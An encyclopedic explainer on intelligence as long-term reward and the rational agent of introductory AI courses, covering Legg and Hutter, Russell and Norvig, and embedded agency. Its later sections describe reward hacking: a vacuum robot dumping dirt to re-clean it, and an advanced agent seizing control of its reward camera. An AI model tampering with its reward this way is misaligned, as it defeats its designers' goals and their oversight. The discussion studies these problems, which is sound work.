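# Intelligence defined as an agent's long-term reward, and the rational agent of introductory AI courses

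## What it means to call an agent intelligent because it earns reward

One common definition of intelligence, especially in artificial intelligence research, is the degree to which an agent's actions earn it reward over the long run in the environments where it acts. The agent may be a person, an animal, a chess program or a robot. How it works inside doesn't matter, so two agents that earn the same reward in the same environments count as equally intelligent, even if one reasons about every move and the other chooses each move from a fixed table.

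In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known version of this definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They turned it into a formula that adds up an agent's performance over all environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Introductory AI courses teach a closely related idea, the rational agent, which picks the action with the best expected performance given what it has observed and what it knows.

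### Agents, environments and reward

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. They take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward, and the agent responding with an action. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter keep every reward between 0 and 1. In one of their toy examples, the agent can observe cold, warm or hot, with rewards of 0.0, 1.0 and 0.3, so an agent that could control the temperature would do best to stay warm.

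A policy is the rule that maps the agent's whole history of observations, rewards and actions to its next action. It can be rigid (always turn left) or partly random (turn left seven times in ten). Legg and Hutter let anything carry out the policy, including a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. They also describe the environment as a rule, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

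The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with later rewards counted for less. Because of chance, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Its value in an environment is its expected return, the average over every way the interaction could go, weighted by probability. The phrase "reward over the long run" refers to this value. For policy π in environment μ, it is V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and E means "the expected value of".

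The informal definition mentions goals, and reward stands in for them. An examiner has to communicate the goal to the agent. Building it in would restrict each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs, cats and most machines. A reward signal works for all of them, much as treats do in animal training. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, because it always seeks more reward, but the examiner can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Legg and Hutter acknowledge, when they discuss animal tests, that the subject has to work out what the task is as well as do it, and that a poor score does not show which of the two went wrong.

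The definition excludes agents with no goal. Legg and Hutter allow that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the vocabulary with a small gambling game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

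Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head. Guessing 1 wins half the time and has an expected reward of $0.50 a round, while guessing either 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of $0.25. Over 100 rounds, the policy "always guess 1" has a value of $50 and "always guess 2" has a value of $25. Someone who always guesses 2 may still come out ahead over ten rounds by luck, but this doesn't change the policy's value.

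Now suppose each coin lands heads with probability p. Two heads come up with probability p², and exactly one head with probability 2p(1 − p). Guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when p² > 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3. By the same reasoning, guessing 0 is best when p < 1/3.

| Chance of heads for each coin | Expected reward, guess 0 | Expected reward, guess 1 | Expected reward, guess 2 |
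|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 0.60 | $0.16 | $0.48 | $0.36 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | $0.11 | $0.44 | $0.44 |
| 0.80 | $0.04 | $0.32 | $0.64 |

A player who does not know the bias can learn it, because the coins are visible after every round, even when the player loses. One such player guesses 1 for twenty rounds, counts the heads among those forty coins, and switches to 2 for good if more than two thirds were heads. If p is 0.8, this player misjudges the coins about one time in fifty and earns about $57 on average over 100 rounds, compared with $32 for always guessing 1 and $64 for always guessing 2.

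So in that one environment the learner earns less than a player that never looks at the coins. With fair coins, however, the learner earns just under $50, while "always guess 2" earns $25. Averaged over the two environments, the learner makes about $53, "always guess 2" makes $44.50 and "always guess 1" makes $41. A single environment rewards whichever fixed habit happens to suit it, so the score reflects an ability to learn only when the agent faces several. This is why the informal definition includes the words "a wide range of environments".

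In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say yes. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note, and a player who wasn't intelligent enough to spot the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the action most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

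That verdict is in tension with value in a single environment. Expected return averages over chance, but this game has none, because the gun always comes out at the thirteenth yes. The dim player's policy therefore has the higher value in this game. The sensible player scores higher only across many games, in most of which a pattern that has held twelve times continues. Legg and Hutter accept this and ask only that a test reward good judgement on average.

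### Where the definition came from

Psychologists and dictionary-makers had been defining intelligence for about a century before anyone proposed this formula. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 of these and later definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The informal definition combines three features that they found recurring in the collection. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

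Many entries in the collection fit this pattern. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and the AI pioneer John McCarthy called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Other entries fit badly, including that of Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use and defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", without mentioning success. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning.

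Legg and Hutter respond to lists of capacities such as reasoning by defining intelligence as the effect of those capacities. An agent without them would do badly in many environments, so a definition based on results covers them without naming them. It also leaves room for capacities that humans lack. This is a reasonable choice, but the experts disagreed on the question. Someone who thinks intelligence *is* reasoning will not accept reward as a substitute, even if agents that reason well also earn high reward.

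The survey is also weaker evidence of agreement than it may look. It shows that some respected psychologists have held similar ideas, but not that psychologists converged on them. *Universal Intelligence* derives the three features from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter chose because they thought the ten shared a similar perspective. A year earlier, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) had derived the same sentence, word for word, from six definitions, and conceded that some researchers would take issue with it. The formula developed separately, from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, and a ranking of agents with AIXI at the top.

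### What kind of claim a definition makes

Whether that matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition, each open to different objections. A chemist who defines gold is making a discovery about a substance, and further study could prove the chemist wrong. A descriptive definition states what a word already means, so a clash with ordinary usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

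The reward definition belongs to a fourth kind, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, where a more exact concept replaces a vague one for some purpose. An explication keeps the central uses of the old word and stipulates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Methodology* points out that there can be no single correct explication, and several can exist side by side for different purposes. Legg and Hutter are not quite consistent about this. In the collection they grant, more defensibly, that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, but in *Universal Intelligence* they say they believe their equation captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense.

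The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the method itself, arguing that to replace a puzzling concept with a tidy one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. Researchers comparing two game-playing programs do lose little by swapping "intelligent" for "earns more reward". But Strawson's objection applies when someone defines intelligence as reward, measures two stock traders by their profits, and announces that the one with higher profits is more intelligent. The audience will take "intelligent" in its ordinary sense, and the definition alone gives them no reason to believe the claim in that sense.

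Carnap proposed four tests for an explication:

- **Similarity.** The new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowable. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left them out, and biology gained from it.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
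- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help people to formulate general laws. Carnap thought numerical concepts usually do this best: "warm" gave way to "warmer" and then to temperature.
- **Simplicity.** The concept should be as simple as the other three tests permit. This one mostly serves to break ties.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the four tests to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that suits both people and machines. A definition has to do acceptably on all four. Defining intelligence as time over 100 metres, for example, would be exact, simple and measurable, but it would fail on similarity. Chen examines reward maximisation and Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" separately. Both do very well on simplicity, but Chen finds problems of varying seriousness on the other three tests.

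Chen's main complaint about similarity is that reward maximisation overrates greedy agents. In the marshmallow experiment, children who waited to eat a treat received more treats later, and most people regard waiting as the cleverer choice. Yet an agent that grabs whatever it can at each moment scores highest at each moment. This objection works against a definition that counts only immediate reward, but not against one that counts the return, because a child who gives up one marshmallow now for two later ends with the larger total. Chen anticipates that reply and answers that a good total may be an accident, since the child may have waited without foreseeing anything. That is true of a single trial, and it is the same problem as with the twenty notes, but accidental success becomes rare over many trials and varied conditions.

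Chen objects that the wider definition includes too much. Tardigrades survive freezing, some viruses infect several host species, and jumping spiders change their hunting pattern to suit the prey, yet few people call any of these very intelligent. These examples are less damaging than they look, because each creature does well at a narrow set of tasks that serve its survival and reproduction, and would earn close to nothing if the reward came from guessing coins. The definition would therefore give them low scores, which is acceptable for a concept that comes in degrees. It still differs from ordinary usage, in which a virus has no intelligence at all, but Carnap's first test allows a difference of that size.

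The difficulty about people is harder to answer. Chen asks how one would compare a person with a program on a puzzle game. The designers built the program to seek a high score, while the person may be playing for fun and willing to give up points for a more enjoyable game. The person's lower score would then reflect their goals as well as their ability. Chen treats this partly as a failure of exactness, because "reward" means a number in a machine and a mixture of hormones and neural circuits in a brain. But the score is exact enough; the problem is that the examiner can't be sure the person is trying to increase it. This mainly makes the definition less fruitful, which Chen judges by whether researchers can test it at affordable cost and whether the results carry over to similar situations outside the test.

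Defining intelligence as reward has a mixed record. Chen credits reward maximisation with success in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Two programs with the same reward signal are also easy to compare. The wider definition is harder to apply. Nobody can list every environment, let alone run an agent in all of them, so any actual test uses a sample that may mislead. A numerical score also does not settle whether the definition is useful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and eventually dropped it.

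The four tests alone do not determine which definition is best. Chen prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, had used nearly the same four tests and arrived at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This makes scarcity part of the meaning of intelligence, while Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention it. According to Chen, when Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked researchers and engineers to rate nine definitions in 2018, Wang's was the most popular, with 56% in agreement.

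## How introductory courses specify a rational agent

Students usually meet the rational agent through an exercise. A lecturer describes a simple machine, often a robot vacuum cleaner, and asks whether its program does the right thing. To answer, students must state what counts as success, what the machine can observe and do, and what it knows beforehand. The exercise comes mostly from one textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its publisher, Pearson, says more than 1,500 universities use the book.

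Russell and Norvig begin the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021) with a section called "What Is AI?", which sorts AI research by whether it compares machines with people or with an ideal of rationality, and by whether it looks at thought or behaviour.

| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Cognitive modelling: reproduce the steps of human thought | "Laws of thought": draw correct conclusions by logic |
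| **Acting** | Turing test: pass for a person in written conversation | Rational agent: act for the best expected outcome |

Russell and Norvig choose the rational agent for two reasons. First, it is more general than the laws of thought, because correct reasoning is only one way to act well. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull back by reflex than to deduce that they should. Second, it suits scientific work, because rationality has an exact mathematical definition that applies to any task. Engineers can often work backwards from that definition to a design that provably meets it, which they can rarely do when the target is human behaviour. Russell and Norvig compare this with flight, which succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

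These are good reasons for an engineer, but they don't show that "intelligent" means "rational", and a psychologist studying how people think has no reason to accept them. Russell and Norvig present rationality as the formal definition of intelligence that some researchers prefer, and they leave the study of actual minds to other books.

### Describing the task

Students first specify an agent's performance measure, environment, actuators (the parts it acts with) and sensors. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig shorten these to PEAS and fill them in for an automated taxi. Its environment includes roads, pedestrians and customers, its actuators include the steering and the horn, and its sensors include cameras and a speedometer. The performance measure includes safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. Some of these aims conflict, so whoever writes the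 measure has to decide how much speed to give up for a smoother ride. Students then do the same for knitting a sweater or exploring the oceans of Titan.

The student also classifies the environment, because this affects how hard the task is. A crossword doesn't change while the solver thinks, the solver can see everything relevant, and no chance is involved. A taxi driver can't see around the lorry ahead, has to predict what other drivers will do, and loses time by hesitating. The driver knows the rules of the road, except perhaps when driving abroad.

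Helmert (2026) uses a household vacuum robot as an example in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel. Its performance measure might count dirt, noise, energy and safety. Helmert leaves the wheels and bump sensors to robotics courses and describes the robot in terms of observations and actions. The robot observes which room it is in, whether the room is dirty, whether its owner is present and how much charge it has. It can vacuum, move to the next room, return to its base or wait.

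### The table and the program

Russell and Norvig call an agent's policy its agent function and separate it from the agent program, the code that produces the actions. Their vacuum world shows why, using a robot and two squares, A and B. The robot senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. A table of the agent function for every sequence of up to ten observations needs 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ rows, or about 1.4 million, but the program needs only three lines: if the square is dirty, clean it; if on A, go right; if on B, go left.

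For chess, the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Russell and Norvig therefore describe the central challenge of AI as finding small programs that behave as well as the table would. Different programs can implement the same function, and an agent's rationality depends only on the function. In *Introduction and Set-based Inference* (2026), the opening lecture of an MIT AI course, a policy may even be "made out of rubber bands", as long as it turns histories into actions.

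### The definition of rationality

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, whatever it has observed so far, picks the action with the highest expected score on its performance measure. The expectation rests on the evidence in those observations and on whatever knowledge the designer built in. What is rational therefore depends on four things:

- the performance measure
- the agent's prior knowledge of the environment
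- the actions open to it
- its observations so far

Gathering information is one of the actions available to a rational agent, and the agent should take it when it raises the expected score. An agent that crosses a road without looking has no evidence of an approaching truck, but crossing can still be irrational because the agent could have looked first. Suppose that reaching the other side earns 10 points, being hit loses 1,000, looking loses 1, and a truck is coming one time in fifty. Crossing without looking has an expected score of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. Looking, and then crossing only if the road is clear, has an expected score of 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8. Staying put scores 0, so a rational agent looks first.

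### The vacuum cleaner, scored two ways

Helmert's vacuum program applies four rules in order. If the battery is at 10% or less, the vacuum returns to base. If the owner is present, it moves to the next room. If the room is dirty, it vacuums. Otherwise it moves to the next room.

According to Helmert, whether this program is perfectly rational depends on how the robot is scored and how its environment changes. The program is perfectly rational if the robot earns +1 for each dirty room it cleans and only the robot's actions change the world, but not if the robot loses 1 point for each dirty room at each step and the yellow room can get dirty by itself. In both cases the robot's actions and observations are reliable.

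A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. There are two rooms, blue and yellow, the owner is out and the battery stays charged. In the unchanging world both rooms start dirty. In the changing world both start clean, and after each action a clean yellow room has a 10% chance of getting dirty. These are the expected scores over 1,000 steps:

| World | Scoring | Helmert's program | Best possible |
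|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only through the robot | +1 per dirty room cleaned | 2 | 2 |
| Changes only through the robot | −1 per dirty room per step | −2 | −2 |
| Yellow room gets dirty by itself | +1 per dirty room cleaned | about 95 | about 100 |
| Yellow room gets dirty by itself | −1 per dirty room per step | about −141 | about −100 |

When nothing is dirty, the program moves the robot back and forth between the rooms. In the unchanging world this doesn't lower its score. In the changing world the robot keeps visiting the blue room, which never gets dirty, while there may be new dirt in the yellow one. A robot that waited in the yellow room would remove the dirt at the next step. So the change in the world is enough to make the program irrational under either scoring, and the penalty lowers its score further. Helmert changes the world and the scoring together, so a student could easily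 think the scoring alone makes the program irrational.

The favourable verdict also depends on the owner being out. If only the robot's actions change the world, an owner sitting in a dirty room will never leave, so the program will always skip that room and miss a point it could have earned.

Whether Russell and Norvig's two-square robot is rational also depends on how the task is specified. They award one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, which makes their three-line program rational as long as clean squares stay clean. If each move loses a point and both squares start clean, the program moves 1,000 times and scores 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, while a robot that checks the other square once and then stops scores 1,999.

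Helmert's +1 for cleaning a dirty room is close to a measure that Russell and Norvig warn against. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt collected, a rational robot can clean the floor, dump the dirt back and clean it up again. The warning dates from the first edition, where *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) describes an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning. Helmert's robot can't do this because it has no way to make dirt. If it had a "dump" action, it could alternate dumping and cleaning and earn about 500 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 2 from cleaning alone.

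Scoring clean squares reverses that ranking. The dumping robot keeps one square dirty about half the time and scores about 1,500 points, while one that doesn't dump scores nearly 2,000. Russell and Norvig advise scoring the result one wants in the environment, not the behaviour one expects to produce it. In the fourth edition, they also doubt that anyone can write down a complete objective for most real tasks.

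### Rational, all-knowing and successful

Russell and Norvig describe someone who crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend, with no traffic in sight, and dies when a cargo door falls off an airliner overhead. Crossing was still rational, because a rational agent maximises expected performance. A perfect agent would maximise actual performance, but nobody could build one without a way to know the future.

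The game of twenty $10 notes is a sharper example of the same point, because the answer that gets the player shot is the one that had been winning notes. A player who is 95% sure that "yes" will win the thirteenth note, and thinks "no" will win it otherwise, expects $9.50 from "yes" and $0.50 from "no". On that evidence, "yes" is the rational answer even though the questioner is about to shoot anyone who says it, and a player who said "no" would only be lucky.

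That verdict holds only if the player has almost no suspicion of the gun. If the player values their life at $10 million, about a one-in-a-million chance of being shot for saying "yes" but not for saying "no" outweighs the $9 difference. Legg and Hutter avoid this by stipulating that the player doesn't know about the gun. In the course definition, the player's prior knowledge determines how much they suspect it, so two players who make the same observations can rationally give different answers.

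Legg and Hutter calculate an agent's value using the environment's true probabilities, but in the course definition a rational agent uses the probabilities that its evidence and prior knowledge support. In 1995 Russell and Norvig added that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors would be more successful but no more rational. A definition based on reward would rank that pedestrian higher, because they would earn more reward.

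A very simple device can also be rational in this sense. Russell and Norvig consider a clock that fails to reset itself when its owner flies from California to Australia. They call it rational because it cannot perceive the journey, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent. They add that if the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in the adjustment, the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer.

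### From reflex agents to learning agents

The third edition then describes several ways to build an agent. A simple reflex agent acts only on its current observation, as both vacuum programs do. This fails when the observation leaves out something the agent needs. Without its location sensor, the two-square robot can't tell which way to go from a clean square. If it always goes left, it gets stuck on A, and if it always goes right, it gets stuck on B. Choosing a direction by coin toss works better and gets it to the other square in two tries on average.

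A model-based agent keeps a record of what it can't currently see. It updates the record using knowledge of how the world changes, both on its own and in response to the agent's actions. The best robot for Helmert's changing world needs such a record because it should wait in the yellow room only after making sure that the blue room is clean, and it can't see the blue room from the yellow one.

A goal-based agent also has a description of the situation it is trying to reach, and it searches for actions that lead there. A taxi at a junction can't choose which way to turn without a destination. If the destination changes, a goal-based taxi can plan a new route, while a reflex taxi would need new rules for every junction. Goals only divide outcomes into good and bad, so they can't rank the many routes that reach the same address. A utility-based agent gives each outcome a number, so it can trade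 speed against safety and weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

Any of these designs can be turned into a learning agent. The original design still chooses the actions, and a learning component modifies it using feedback from a "critic", which applies a fixed standard of performance. For example, a taxi can learn that violent manoeuvres are a mistake when badly shaken passengers don't tip. Another component suggests experiments, such as trying the brakes on a wet road.

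Russell and Norvig use the sphex wasp as an example of a creature that fails to learn. The wasp leaves a caterpillar at the mouth of her burrow while she checks inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after this has happened dozens of times.

The definition of rationality doesn't rank these designs by intelligence, since a simple reflex agent can be perfectly rational in a simple enough world and a learning agent can perform poorly. The more elaborate designs are useful because they can cope when the world is hidden, changing or unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter's phrase "wide range of environments" is meant to capture this ability. Russell and Norvig come close to the same idea when they define a rational agent for a class of environments as one that maximises average performance over the class.

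### Performance measure, utility and reward

These three terms all refer to numbers that say how well things are going, and lecturers often swap them. Helmert lists utility, reward and cost as common names for the performance measure. In Russell and Norvig's account they have different jobs:

| Term | Where it is | What it scores | In the two-square world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Outside the agent, with the designer or examiner | The sequence of states that the environment goes through | One point per clean square per step |
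| Utility | Inside the agent, if the agent has a utility function | The outcomes that the agent compares when choosing | The program's own figure for how good it is to have both squares clean |
| Reward | In the feedback that arrives with each observation | How good the agent's situation is at that step | A +1 signal when the floor under the robot is clean |

Russell and Norvig call a utility function "essentially an internalization of the performance measure." An agent that maximises its expected utility is rational by the performance measure only if its utility function agrees with that measure. An agent can also be rational without a utility function, as the three-line vacuum program is in a suitable environment.

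Reward can also differ from the performance measure. In the table's example, the reward comes from a sensor that detects only the floor under the robot. A robot that parks on a clean square collects the maximum reward, 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, even if the other square stays dirty. Its score on the performance measure is 1,000 out of a possible 2,000. Legg and Hutter remove this difference by making total reward the performance measure, so the examiner must make sure that the reward signal tracks the intended goal.

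### How the courses word it

Most courses define rationality carefully but cover intelligence only briefly. In the autumn 2021 version of *CS 188*, Berkeley's introductory course, Dragan and Abbeel define rationality as "maximizing your expected utility". Several of their slides contain only that instruction, and they suggest that "Computational Rationality" would be a better title for the course. MIT adds the word "future" and considers horizons of one step, many steps or infinitely many. Russell and Norvig were also explicit about time in the 1995 edition of their textbook. They wanted to measure performance over the long run, whether a shift or a lifetime, because scoring a robot on its first hour would favour one that starts fast and then stops.

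At the University of Waterloo, Poupart (2026) begins *Course Introduction* by asking what intelligence is. Poupart quotes a dictionary definition ("the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge"), asks which human or animal abilities are signs of intelligence, and then presents Russell and Norvig's grid and adopts the rational agent. Poupart does not use the dictionary definition in the account of rationality that follows.

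David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, is an exception because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. An agent acts intelligently to the extent that it suits its actions to its circumstances, goals and limitations, takes account of short-term and long-term consequences, learns from experience, and adapts to new environments and goals. This definition is closer to intelligence as long-term reward than the Berkeley or MIT wording is, but it has no rule for combining the four aspects into a score.

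Poole and Mackworth hold that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good, but they also judge an action partly by the agent's limitations. These two standards are in tension. If a pocket calculator and a supercomputer play equally bad chess, they are equally good by the first standard, but the supercomputer is worse by the second because it has the computing power to play better.

The University of Illinois uses Poole and Mackworth's book. In *Introduction to AI*, the first lecture there, Hasegawa-Johnson (2026) quotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence beside the American Psychological Association's, which lists abilities such as reasoning and learning from experience. Students also have to consider whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are intelligent. The two definitions could easily lead to different answers, and Hasegawa-Johnson doesn't choose between them in the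 slides.

In these 2026 examples, the dominance of language models has changed the material around the definition of a rational agent more than the definition itself. Poupart introduces the language model as the largest probabilistic model ever built, some slides before defining a rational agent in Russell and Norvig's terms. MIT's lecture points out that "agentic" systems often use language models to choose actions, which makes them agents in the standard sense. At the University of Utah, Brown opens the 2026 course *CS 5955/6955 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* with chatbots, image generators and warnings about AI risk, then presents the four-way grid, followed by the agent that maximises expected utility.

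This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the courses share materials. Brown adapted slides from Berkeley, and so did Jamshidi (2026) for *CSCE 580* at the University of South Carolina. Berkeley, MIT and Waterloo all draw on or recommend Russell and Norvig. A lecturer may keep the rational agent because it still organises the field well, or because the existing slides use it.

Listing a textbook on the syllabus is weak evidence of what a course teaches. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) compares the 2023 and 2026 versions of an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell. Both list Russell and Norvig, but Pisan says that neither was really based on the book. The 2026 plan kept the classical projects on search and reinforcement learning and added several weeks for students to build a language model. When time ran short, the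 course used those weeks for team projects and reduced the language model to an optional reading. Students still encountered the maximising agent at the start of the term, when they played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which they act as one.

A course designed around language models can instead introduce agents after the technology used to build them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accompanies a graduate course of 14 lectures that starts with language modelling and then covers reasoning, agents, tools and social simulation. But this course is more specialised than the introductory ones and doesn't have to introduce the whole of AI.

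## Where the agent ends and who sets its objective

Scoring an agent by its reward requires first deciding what belongs to the agent and what produces the reward. Both are obvious in the Two Coins Game, but less obvious for a student with a calculator or a program that can edit the file holding its own score.

### Drawing the boundary

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat anything the agent can't change at will as part of its environment, so the boundary between the two need not match the surface of a body. A vacuum robot's program controls whether it sends a "turn left" signal but not whether the wheels grip, so the wheels belong to the environment, along with the battery and the bump sensors. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows. A Rubik's cube is part of the environment even for someone who knows exactly how it turns. The reward is also outside the agent,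 even if a chip inside the robot's casing computes it.

This convention still leaves the examiner some choice. Suppose a student scores 40 out of 100 on an arithmetic paper unaided and 95 with a calculator. If the calculator is part of the environment, pressing its keys is an action and its display is an observation. If it is part of the agent, the agent is the student and calculator together. The score with the calculator is 95 either way. But Legg and Hutter's definition combines scores from many environments, and an agent that includes the calculator has it in all of them. Over two such papers, only one of which comes with a calculator, the student alone averages 67.5, while the student and calculator together average 95.

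Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can identify an agent without making choices of this kind. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

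- The boundary around a person holding a stick can include the stick or leave it out. The boundary around a learning program can take in its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. One reasonable set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none.
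- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out takes a principle about which goals are meaningful.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Only their point about boundaries has much force against the reward definition. Legg and Hutter's examiner supplies the goal as a reward signal, so nobody has to discover the agent's "real" goal, and their definition measures results whether or not the agent adapts. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice need not be arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame too, yet a traffic officer has good reason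 to measure it relative to the road. An examiner can likewise choose a frame that suits the purpose of the score, and should allow a calculator when testing a bookkeeper for a job but not when checking whether a child can multiply.

### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter concede, in reply to critics, that letting the environment send the reward is a simplification, because "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment." The universe does not assign rewards to particular agents. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain arises inside the person.

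That suggests moving the reward into the agent, but an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum at every step. Legg and Hutter say their framework would then be meaningless, and they compare this to a person taking drugs. In the Two Coins Game, a player who could write down any score would record $100 after 100 rounds without looking at the coins, while the best honest player expects $50 with fair coins. The player could do the same in every other environment, so we could not infer the player's ability from a perfect score.

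Legg and Hutter think a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives the agent its reward. For the two-square vacuum robot, the goal system would be whatever counts the clean squares. They include it in the environment anyway to keep the definition simple. This is harmless in a simulated test if the agent cannot reach the scoring code. Outside a simulation, the goal system is a sensor, a computer or a person, and the agent may be able to reach it.

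### An agent inside its own environment

The formal setup also treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller to mark where she ends, she is too small to hold a full model of the world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

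Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but is uncomputable, so no environment that it considers can contain an agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that the first one considers, and mathematical results that assume it is inside that class no longer apply.

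An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can run into trouble with even a trivial choice. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it can work out that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, and the usual formula for the expected result of taking the $5 then requires dividing zero by zero.

A program that relies on logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". It would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The program can prove that a proof of the statement would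 make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Researchers have begun to study versions of AIXI that don't separate the agent from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

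For someone who only wants to score agents, the main difficulty is that a policy's value is defined for a policy that stays the same throughout. An examiner can guarantee this for a chess program but not for a household robot, because a fall may damage the robot's memory or its owner may install an update halfway through. The examiner could instead score everything that follows from switching the robot on, including the effects of any update, but that score would partly measure the work of whoever wrote the update.

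### Whether a capable agent would seize its reward

If the agent and the goal system are in the same world, the agent may be able to tamper with its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

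So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell from past data which one determines the reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees. This problem arises because the reward has to be delivered through a physical device, not because the objective was badly written, since the box is always right.

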